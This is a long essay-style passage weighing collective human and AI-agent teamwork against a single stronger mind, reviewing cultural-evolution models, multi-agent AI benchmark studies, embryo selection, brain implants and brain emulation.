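In *The Cultural Niche* (2011), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, writing with Peter Richerson, argue that people are not clever enough individually to work out how to survive in most of the places where they live. They say people succeed mainly by inheriting techniques that generations of others improved, often without understanding why these work. Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) calls the result a collective brain. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose members starved in the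 Australian interior in 1861 while Aboriginal people lived around them. The explorers had learned to eat a local fern, nardoo, but not all the steps needed to make it safe.

Henrich gave the idea a mathematical form in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person alive. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread β, and now and then someone surpasses the model. The average skill then changes each generation by

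−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

so it rises only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is six times β, the skill needs about 230 people to survive. If α is eight times β, it needs about 1,700. This is best-of-N again, except that the next generation starts from the best attempt, so even a small gain compounds.

The model also implies that a shrinking or isolated population will lose its hardest skills. Henrich thought this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 people had about two dozen kinds of tools, far fewer than mainland groups, and no longer made the bone tools that archaeologists find in older layers.

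Michelle Kline and Boyd looked for the same effect across ten island societies in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010). Malekula had 13 kinds of fishing and shellfishing tool for 1,100 people, Tonga had 55 for 17,500, and Hawaii had 71 for 275,000. The returns diminish quickly, as Hawaii had 250 times Malekula's population but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool. The relation is also loose, and the Trobriand Islands had just 19 kinds for 8,000 people.

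Laboratory experiments can change group size directly. Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets over repeated rounds. The larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) passed an image-editing task down ten "generations" of students. Some students could learn from five people in the previous generation and others from only one. By the end, the least skilled student who could learn from five people was better than the most skilled student who could learn from only one.

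But when Caldwell and Millen (2010) had people build paper aeroplanes, seeing more models did not help. More contact can even do harm. Derex and Boyd (2016) found that partly separated groups developed more complex solutions than fully connected ones, whose members soon all copied the same approach.

The historical evidence has drawn heavier criticism. *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) argues that learners often can't identify or reach the most skilled person, and that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on environment than on population. Tasmanians may have dropped tools they no longer needed, and data from ten islands and the single case of Tasmania can't rule that out. The experiments show that larger groups can preserve a skill, but not that population size explains human technology.

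### The chimpanzee reply

Those who expect a single mind to dominate can point to chimpanzees as a good counterexample to this evidence. Chimpanzees live in groups and learn from one another, and probably more than 150,000 live in the wild, yet they have nothing like the technology that 4,000 Tasmanians kept. Yudkowsky uses the same comparison to argue that humans can do enormously more than chimpanzees because of a brain that is a few times larger but built on much the same plan. On this view, individual ability had to pass a threshold before numbers made any difference.

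Dean and colleagues (2012) gave chimpanzees and groups of nursery-school children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the last stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it, after more than 30 hours. The children showed one another what to do, copied one another and shared their rewards, and those who did so most got furthest.

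Wild chimpanzees live in separate communities of at most a couple of hundred, so nobody has tried the experiment with a large connected population of them. They can also learn things they don't invent. When van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees a box that took several steps to open, none solved it in three months, but 14 learned how after the researchers trained one animal in each group. Under Henrich's formula, however, if chimpanzees copy so badly that α is 20 times β, they would need a connected population of about 270 million to keep the skill.

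Henrich accepts that individual humans must differ from chimpanzees, but he thinks the important difference is how well humans learn from others. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on tests of space, quantities, and cause and effect. On social tests, including learning a solution by watching someone, the children succeeded about twice as often. It also supports his view that people 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but no cities, writing or metal.

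The chimpanzee reply is right that a threshold came first, but it would favour a lone superintelligence only if there were another threshold above human ability. A machine might cross one by working with ideas that no person could follow, even with a patient teacher. If people can learn or use its discoveries, those can still become part of shared knowledge. An AI system already has one advantage over Henrich's learners: its owner can copy a skill exactly, which makes α zero. But exact copying also removes the variation that occasionally produces something better, so the copies would have to improve some other way.

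## How teams of AI agents do against a single stronger agent

Comparisons between groups and individuals are easier to control with AI agents than with chess players or islanders. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Researchers can build a team from copies of one model, give a lone agent the same budget and repeat the comparison dozens of times. Their results still conflict, mostly because studies differ in what they keep equal between the team and the lone agent.

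### Where teams win

Teams did best in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, who chose 12 tasks that a program could score, from speeding up code for graphics chips to writing a formal mathematical proof. Their main model was Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model with 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each agent worked for 12 hours. The researchers compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten and, on four of the tasks, with a single team of 100. Teammates had no manager but shared a forum, where they posted what they had tried and how it had scored.

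The best of the ten teams beat the best of the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. Ten teams of ten also beat the team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. Agents tend to copy whichever teammate is ahead, and in one run six of eight resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes. Wang and colleagues think this copying helps ten agents but makes a hundred settle on one idea, as the people in Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups largely did. Their evidence on large teams is limited because they ran each size only one to five times, and because the forum's index showed agents in the largest teams only the newest and unread posts.

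At equal cost, the small model could also compete with GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the small model's teams won on four of eight tasks. On the proof task, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one team of ten, but five such agents cost as much as eight teams, and the best of those teams scored 52.0 against 47.9 for GPT-5.6-sol.

Lone agents would have been very unlikely to close that gap just by making more attempts. The average lone Qwen agent scored 3.5 on the proof, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so 47.9 was almost ten standard deviations above the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, even a trillion attempts would probably not reach it. The real scores don't follow one closely, but the best of 100 attempts was still only 19. Teamwork raised the average score to 23.2 and the standard deviation to 15.7, which made a handful of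 attempts enough to close the gap.

However, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol only as lone agents, and anyone with a strong model can also run a team of copies. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch, without the internet. These teams had no manager either. Each agent claimed a piece of the work, tested it and merged it into the shared code. On five of the hardest programs in a standard collection, a lone agent's version passed 19.3% of the tests on average, and the versions by 8, 32 and 128 agents passed 20.7%, 26.5% and 28.8%. The pass rate for one of the five, the document converter pandoc, rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

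Larger teams also made faster early progress. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while eight agents needed an hour and a half. But each doubling of the team multiplied the pass rate by only about 1.05 or 1.06, a small gain for twice as many agents. Zhan and colleagues gave every team the same model and deadline but did not equalize computing, and 1,024 agents can use about a thousand times as much as one. They did not compare the 1,024-agent team with 1,024 separate attempts or with one agent that had more time.

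Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, tested whether teamwork could make up for using a smaller model. They built a team from Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters, in which a coordinator planned the work and assigned jobs to a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader. They compared it with a single Qwen3 model that had 32 billion parameters and the same tools, but they set no common limit on how much computing the two sides could use. The team won by 55% to 45% on AIME, a school mathematics competition. It tied at 23% on GAIA, a test of tool use, and was slightly behind on three other tests. All the AIME scores are multiples of one-sixtieth, so the ten-point lead is probably six answers out of 60.

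The coordinator had the most effect on the team's score. When it reasoned step by step before acting, the size of its helpers made almost no difference: the team scored 23.0% on GAIA with 1.7-billion-parameter helpers and 23.6% with 32-billion-parameter ones. Żywot and colleagues attribute this to the coordinator's capacity, but whether it reasoned mattered more than its size. When every agent reasoned, teams with 8-billion-parameter helpers scored 24.8% with the 8-billion coordinator and only 21.2% with a 32-billion one.

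### Where one agent does as well

Teams usually write much more than lone agents do, so part of their advantage may come from thinking for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage by giving both sides the same number of thinking tokens, the word fragments that a model writes while it reasons. They tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families and five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts. Neither side could reason usefully with only 100 tokens, but at every larger budget the lone agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best. At 500 tokens, it answered 39.0% of the questions correctly on average, against 38.0% for teams that debated and 34.2% for teams that split each question into parts.

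Tran and Kiela's explanation is that messages can only lose information, which is also why Liu and colleagues' trees of agents are no better than one agent that can read everything. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that the lone agent has read, and M the messages that teammates write from it. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another.

The inequality is correct but covers less than it seems to. Real models overlook things in long texts, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team that filters and divides the text might then do better. Often the necessary information is already available, and extra agents can help by doing more of the searching even if they bring no new facts. For example, the axioms of mathematics already determine whether a proof works, and a mathematician who cannot find one mainly lacks time to search.

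Whether a team does better than a single agent depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, giving lone agents and teams the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On planning in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Amdahl's law explains why extra agents add little to such a task. With a fixed budget, they make the result worse because the agents must split the budget and spend some of it on messages.

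Teams also tended to do worse than a lone agent on tasks where the lone agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. By the researchers' measure, teams whose members did not check one another amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that checked the work. The statistical model Kim and colleagues fitted to their results correctly predicted the best design in 87% of new cases but explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide.

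*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used an older style of experiment, in which one to eight copies of a model discussed exam questions in turn. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy often rose with the first few agents and then fell. Large groups reduced accuracy most in logic and algebra, and less on factual questions. Adding agents did not reliably help models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at any group size. The models date from 2024, and each subject had only 17 questions.

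### Why the studies disagree

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of this kind, including those of Tran and Kiela and of Kim and colleagues. Many researchers had compared a team with one quick attempt by a lone model. Teams beat that single attempt in 123 comparisons for which the studies also reported a tougher baseline, such as a vote among several separate attempts by the same model. In 53 of those 123, the team did not beat the tougher baseline. Across all 474 comparisons with repeated attempts or a matched budget, teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the lone model.

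In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time. A simple vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time, but after the same agents debated, they were right only 71.5% of the time. Debate therefore lowered accuracy by about three points, though it would seem helpful if compared only with a single attempt.

A vote among five is still too weak an opponent, because a debate costs much more than five attempts. If K agents debate for T rounds and each rereads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

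K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate attempts, where r is the answer's share of the text in one attempt. Five agents who debate for three rounds, with questions as long as the answers, use as much as 35 attempts.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of how discussion can make answers worse. Suppose each round corrects a fraction u of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction d of the right ones. If a fraction p of the answers are right beforehand, the round changes that fraction by

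(1 − p) × u − p × d

which is negative whenever p is greater than u / (u + d). If discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones, it helps agents who are right less than 60% of the time and harms those who are right more often. Something similar may lie behind the 45% threshold that Kim and colleagues found, although their tasks involve long series of actions instead of single answers.

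A reliable checker removes the threshold, because if a program rejects every change for the worse, d is zero and discussion can only help. Wang and colleagues let their lone agents use the scoring program too, and ran as many of them as there were agents in the teams, so the teams' wins on those tasks don't depend on a weak opponent. The 1,024 agents on pandoc were compared with only a single attempt, so that result might not hold against a tougher opponent.

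Agreement among agents is a poor substitute for a checker. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with a model of 8 billion parameters, debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of exam questions, compared with only 2.4% for five separate attempts.

The average loss of 4.2 points doesn't show that teams usually lose, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not choose the nine studies at random, and six of them were sceptical audits of teams. He says teams might have an advantage when they have a good checker, when their members make different mistakes, or when their members start with different information.

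### When nobody has all the facts

A team should have an advantage when its members hold different information, but agents can be very bad at sharing it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents a choice between four candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong candidate, and each agent also had some private facts that favoured the right one. After a debate, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases. One agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time.

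Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured this kind of loss in 11 models on 32 tasks, such as finding a route or satisfying a set of constraints. Most models could solve the tasks easily alone. The researchers gave one agent all the information, then split it between two copies of the same model that could exchange messages. The "tax" is

score of one agent with everything − score of two agents with half each

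The weakest models lost about half their score. Stronger models lost less, but even the best lost some. Pairs that failed made up facts, did not ask each other for what they lacked, did not put both halves together, or accepted a partner's answer without working it out again. Instructions that warned against these four mistakes recovered a substantial part of the loss. The models therefore needed good habits of conversation as well as good reasoning, and some of those habits are easy to teach.

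These experiments favor the lone agent because it receives all the information without having to gather it. Outside a laboratory, one person knows what a customer wants and another knows why a machine keeps failing. A single superintelligence would have to collect such facts, and some people might prefer not to share them. The shrinking penalty for working as a team also helps both sides, because it makes teams of future agents look more promising whether they belong to everyone or to one owner.

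### Speed and organisation

A team of agents may answer sooner than one agent with the same budget, even if its answer is no better. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation in which a chief executive agent could hire up to eight specialists. Every agent received the same reward for the group's result. They then compared the organisation with one agent working normally, one agent that had to write as many tokens as the whole organisation, and eight agents that worked separately before a ninth run of the model picked an answer.

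| Type of task | One agent | Organisation | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Searching for obscure facts | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

Where the organisation beat one agent, most of its gain came from using more tokens. A single agent given the same number of tokens achieved about four-fifths of that gain, and eight agents working separately scored less than a point below the organisation on average. But the organisation reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single agent and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents. It took 48 minutes on one Olympiad problem, while the single agent took 132. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from logs, assuming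 that agents write at a fixed speed.

Training also mattered. Two comparable models that had not been trained to work in the organisation each scored lower with it than alone on 12 of 16 tests. Most experiments on teams use models trained to work alone, which may partly explain the losses in those experiments.

Researchers disagree about whether a team needs a manager. A coordinator helped the teams studied by Żywot and by Kim, but when Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of each team, scores fell. On a task about tracing groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager. The workers in the managed teams could not hear from one another, and all of them had to wait for the manager. Small teams with simple jobs may not have this problem, but ten agents working for 12 hours can produce more information than one manager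 can pass on.

The software company Cursor got around the bottleneck by using many planners. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how the company had agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, organised under either an older or a newer system, with the same models and the same time. In the newer system, planners divided the job and made the design decisions, workers wrote the code, and neutral agents settled conflicting edits. After four hours, its versions passed 73% to 85% of the tests, while those from the older system passed 11% to 77%. In one run of the older system, agents made 68,000 changes in two hours and produced more than 70,000 conflicts. With the same model, the newer system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours.

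A good plan also let cheap models do most of the work. The job cost $10,565 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in every role, but $1,339 with Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and a cheap model as worker. Both teams eventually passed every test. Cursor graded its single-agent runs informally, so this experiment compares teams only with one another. Still, a society with limited access to the best model could use it to plan work that weaker models carry out.

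### A society without a plan

Large numbers of AI agents achieve very little without organisation. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment as they like. The researchers posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, and the discussions under the posts reached the right answer for 0.14% of them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that often power MoltBook's agents, answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly on their own.

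The society therefore did far worse than its best members, but mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments. On the 35 questions that received comments, the discussions got three right and the two models got five and seven. That difference is too small to show that discussion did harm. The researchers also posted school-level arithmetic problems and split the facts needed to solve them across several comments. Agents ignored 93 of the 103 posts, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted a solution were correct.

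MoltBook's agents had no particular reason to answer a stranger's question, whereas wages, prices and reputations give people reasons to work on problems that others want solved. The 1,024 agents that rebuilt pandoc had no manager, but they had a common goal, a way to claim work and tests that showed whether the work succeeded. A society of augmented people would need something equivalent, and markets and science already provide much of it.

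### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether the speed in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, for a fluid under a smooth outside force.

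On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on several great open problems. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and its staff later used an AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 concurrent agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. On this problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another model then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that software could check.

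Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price.

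Nobody can tell how much of the success came from teamwork. OpenAI did not report trying a single agent, or 10,000 agents that could not communicate. It also replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through, and people made some of the important decisions, such as where to move the agents. At 50 tokens a second, the speed that Zarov and colleagues assume, one agent would have needed about 82 years to write as much as the agents did in less than four days. A single agent might have found the proof with far less writing, but only by guessing well which approaches to skip.

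The 10,000 agents all ran one company's private model, so they belong on the owner's side of the comparison. Their proof is good evidence that an owner can organise copies of a strong model into a productive team, but it doesn't provide any evidence that a society with weaker models could have kept up.

### Several voices in one chain of thought

One agent may already contain something like a team. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, studied what two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote while working on 8,262 problems. Another AI model labelled exchanges in the text that resembled a conversation, and its labels largely agreed with a human's. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers than that of an ordinary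 model with the same origins, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective.

The researchers then tested whether these exchanges help. When they amplified an internal feature associated with surprise in conversation in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, accuracy rose. When they rewarded small models only for correct, properly formatted answers, the models began to question themselves more often. Models first trained on conversations improved faster than models first trained on monologues, especially early in the reward-based training.

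So talking a problem through in several voices probably helps a model reason, but that doesn't mean the model contains several minds. The voices come from the same parameters, so they lack the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. The researchers also didn't compare one model's voices with a team of separate agents.

Evans and colleagues treat the finding as support for their social view of intelligence, but it supports Voss's view at least as much. If one agent can usefully argue with itself as it reasons, it gets part of the benefit of a team without having to exchange messages. That may be one reason lone agents did so well in Tran and Kiela's experiment. Lone agents still cannot work on several parts of a problem at once or use facts that nobody has given them.

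## How far people can be augmented, and how soon

A society can also improve its members instead of adding more of them. Against a much stronger mind, a modest rise in everyone's ability can help more than having a hundred times as many people. AI tools are the quickest way to raise what a person can do, but they leave the person with an ordinary brain, and changing the brain is much slower.

The biggest gains so far came from ordinary improvements in living conditions. *SRG 4*, part of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, though the rise may be ending. The cause is unsettled, but readers who discussed the guide suggested better nutrition, less exposure to lead and smaller families. One put the average gain from correcting iodine deficiency at 3 or 4 points. Most of these improvements work only once,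 since a well-fed child gains nothing from more food. Bostrom doubted that drugs would add much.

### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, and a couple may end up with several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each one, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. This is best-of-N again, so on average the chosen embryo beats a random one by

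expected gain = a_N × spread of predicted scores among siblings

where the spread is a standard deviation. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed a spread of 7.5 IQ points. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and they took common genetic variants to account for half of the variance. Siblings share half their genetic material on average, so only half of that half varies within a family. A quarter of the variance means half of the standard deviation, or 7.5 points. For a score that accounts for a fraction R² of the variance, the same reasoning gives

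spread = 15 × √(R² / 2)

With Shulman and Bostrom's spread, selecting the best of two embryos would gain about 4 IQ points (a_N = 0.56), and selecting the best of a thousand would gain about 24 (a_N = 3.24).

These figures assume that the score captures the effect of every common variant perfectly, which no existing score does. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Nucleus Genomics released a score that accounts for about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings. Setting R² to 0.19 gives a spread of 4.6 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos then gains about 7 points, which agrees with the company's own estimate.

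| Embryos | a_N | Gain with a spread of 7.5 | Gain with a spread of 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.0 |

Nucleus advertises a larger number, 14 points, but that is the gap between the best and worst embryos in a batch of ten. It overstates the average benefit of selection, because parents who chose without the test would not always get the worst embryo.

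Other estimates are mostly lower. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing among five embryos would yield about 2.5 points and among ten about 3. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) report in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* that scores predict up to 11% of the variance among unrelated people. Even if scores predicted as well between siblings, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain only 5.4 points. They probably predict less well, because some of the 11% probably reflects differences between families, which don't help in choosing between siblings. Nucleus also adjusted its 19% upwards because its test, a short quiz taken by volunteers in a British health study, measures ability imprecisely. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since parents care about ability and not quiz scores, but it makes the result depend on how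 unreliable the quiz is.

An average gain is also a poor guide to how any one child will turn out. If siblings' true IQs have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, the higher-scoring of two embryos would be the more intelligent only about 64% of the time. An advertising watchdog told Nucleus to stop implying that it could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that 6 points is less than the average difference of 8 points between one person's scores on the same test a month apart. That should discourage a parent more than a government, because random testing errors cancel out over a million children and a real average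 gain of 6 points would remain.

A bigger problem for a society is how few embryos most couples have. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, estimated that choosing from ten embryos with the best genetic scores of 2016 could add about 3 IQ points. The expected gain fell to 0.4 to 0.7 points after accounting for how many eggs real patients produced and for embryos that failed to survive freezing or to implant. Better scores have since raised the 3-point estimate, but they don't increase the number of eggs a patient produces.

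If everyone nevertheless gained 7 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would roughly quadruple, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 175. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that no more than about a tenth of Americans would ever go through IVF for this purpose. If only a tenth of children gained the 7 points, the number above 145 would rise by about a third. The additional exceptional scientists would be valuable, but they would all still be within the present human range.

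They would also take a long time to arrive. The first baby chosen by polygenic score was born in 2020, and Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the company involved screened only for health. Companies began selling IQ predictions for embryos in 2025, so any child chosen for intelligence is still a baby, and nobody has been able to check the predictions on one. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* describes a woman who paid Nucleus about $10,000 to screen her embryos, mainly for health. If she has a child in 2027 who becomes a scientist, that child will start research in the late 2040s.

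### Stronger genetic methods

To get much further, a laboratory would have to choose more than once. Iterated embryo selection is a proposal to fit many generations of breeding into a few years. Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes Shulman and Bostrom's description of the steps:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
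3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up to a large one.

Only embryos from the last round would become children. If each round added 7 IQ points, ten rounds would add 70 points, or almost five standard deviations, in about five years. An average family's child would then have an IQ of 170. This is why *SRG 4* lists as a possible result a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

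The 70 points are an extrapolation, though, and probably too high. Selection reduces the genetic variation available, so later rounds would add less. The scores come from studies of ordinary people, and nobody knows whether the effects of thousands of variants still simply add up in a combination that no one has ever had. The method also can't produce variants that the original donors lacked. It would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them.

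No one can yet carry out the second step in people either. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* calls it the main technical obstacle and cites a median forecast by users of the prediction site Metaculus that the first baby from sperm or eggs made from stem cells will be born by 2033. If a laboratory then needed five years for ten rounds, the first highly selected children would be born around 2039 and start research around 2060. Many parents might not want to have children this way. In surveys, between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, although Shulman and Bostrom note that IVF was similarly unpopular until the first healthy baby was born in 1978.

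*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* compares several other methods. If laboratories could grow eggs from skin cells, couples could choose from hundreds of embryos and raise their child's expected intelligence by one or two standard deviations in a single round. Cloning an exceptionally intelligent person might add three or four, without anyone needing to know which genes matter, but the clone could never exceed the donor, and cloning people is illegal in many countries. Building a whole genome from scratch could in theory combine the best version of every variant, at an estimated cost of about a billion dollars.

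Gene editing would change variants directly instead of selecting among combinations that arise by chance, but it requires better knowledge of which variants affect intelligence. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a variant that has no effect can still predict intelligence if it is usually inherited with one that does. Such a variant is good enough for choosing an embryo, but editing it would achieve nothing. Even the right edit adds very little, and each one risks damaging the DNA somewhere else.

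Editing genes in adult brains is the most attractive option when speed matters, because it could help people who are already working scientists, but it is only a proposal. If a typical edit were worth a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would require 75 correct edits per neuron in a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Many of the variants may also act mainly while the brain is growing, in which case editing them in adults would be too late.

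### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain implant could help an adult within months of surgery. Its electrodes would connect the brain to a computer, so that the person could send and receive information without using hands or eyes. To make a healthy person cleverer, the implant would have to do this better than hands and eyes already do.

It would be hard for an implant to improve on the input side, because a screen is already a fast and safe way to put information into a brain. To teach someone chemistry faster than a textbook could, an implant would have to translate it into the form in which that person's brain stores knowledge. Bostrom argued that each brain represents ideas in its own way, which also rules out copying a skill directly from one brain to another. He added that surgery is risky, and that other parts of the brain would probably limit a person's thinking even if information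 came in faster.

Output is easier to measure. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the results published by Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, which put its first device in a person in January 2024. An able-bodied person with a mouse sends about 8 to 10 bits of information a second. Several of the company's paralysed users have reached that range, and one passed 10 bits a second in his first week. Users have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving different fingers. One user, who had lost the use of his arms and legs ten years earlier, has gone back to university to study neuroscience.

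So the best results in people restore roughly what an able-bodied person can already do. Going beyond that might help less than expected. By Amdahl's law, a researcher who spends a tenth of her time typing and clicking, and the rest reading, thinking and waiting, would get only 11% more done if typing and clicking became instantaneous. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces more than 2,000 words a minute, about fifty times as many as the fastest of these users, and it thinks as fast as it writes.

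Neuralink's trials are still small, with 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that American regulators allowed the company that month to begin a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Neuralink said that people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be able to join, but it has not said how large the trial will be or how long it will last. Surgeons would have to find the operation very safe before they offered it to healthy people, and somebody would still have to invent an implant that helps them think.

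### Copying the brain

In whole brain emulation, engineers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then run a working model of it entirely on a computer. If the model were accurate enough, it would remember the person's childhood, know what she knew and behave as she would.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a map of connections doesn't show how strongly each one acts or how it changes as the brain learns. Any predicted date for emulating a human brain is not much better than a guess.

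Brain emulation could bring far larger gains than any genetic change. A child with an IQ of 170 still thinks at a biological speed and can be in only one place. A commenter on *SRG 4* observed that even someone far cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann could not become an expert in every field, because there would not be enough time to learn them all. An emulation could copy itself and assign each copy a different field. A hundred copies of one engineer, each running at a hundred times normal speed, would do 10,000 years of engineering in a year, except where they had to wait for experiments. They would all start out with her blind spots, however.

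Such an engineer is hard to classify as either an augmented person or an AI. She began as a person, with friends and a sense of right and wrong, but she is now software that an owner can copy, pause, speed up or edit. Access again determines which side she is on. She is a very capable member of the augmented society if she rents her own computers and sells her work, but she becomes part of a company's lead, perhaps against her will, if the company owns the computers and keeps all the copies for itself.

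Emulation also weakens Voss's claim that machines are easier to improve than brains, because an emulated brain is a machine. Engineers could change a copy, see whether it thought better and restore the original if it didn't, though doing this to a person would be ethically horrifying if it went wrong. The brain did not evolve to be easy to edit, so an AI built by engineers might still improve faster.

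### Whether augmentation can come in time

Bostrom thought in 2014 that emulation and biological enhancement would probably succeed after enough incremental progress, but that the path to AI was less clear. Since then, AI has advanced much faster than either.

Voss expected this for a more general reason, which was that a machine able to enhance people greatly could enhance itself even more. Good's argument about an ultraintelligent machine also applies to people, as another commenter on *SRG 4* suggested. Sufficiently clever people could work out how to produce still cleverer people, who could do the same again. But each round takes more than twenty years with embryo selection, while an AI developer can train several new models in a year.

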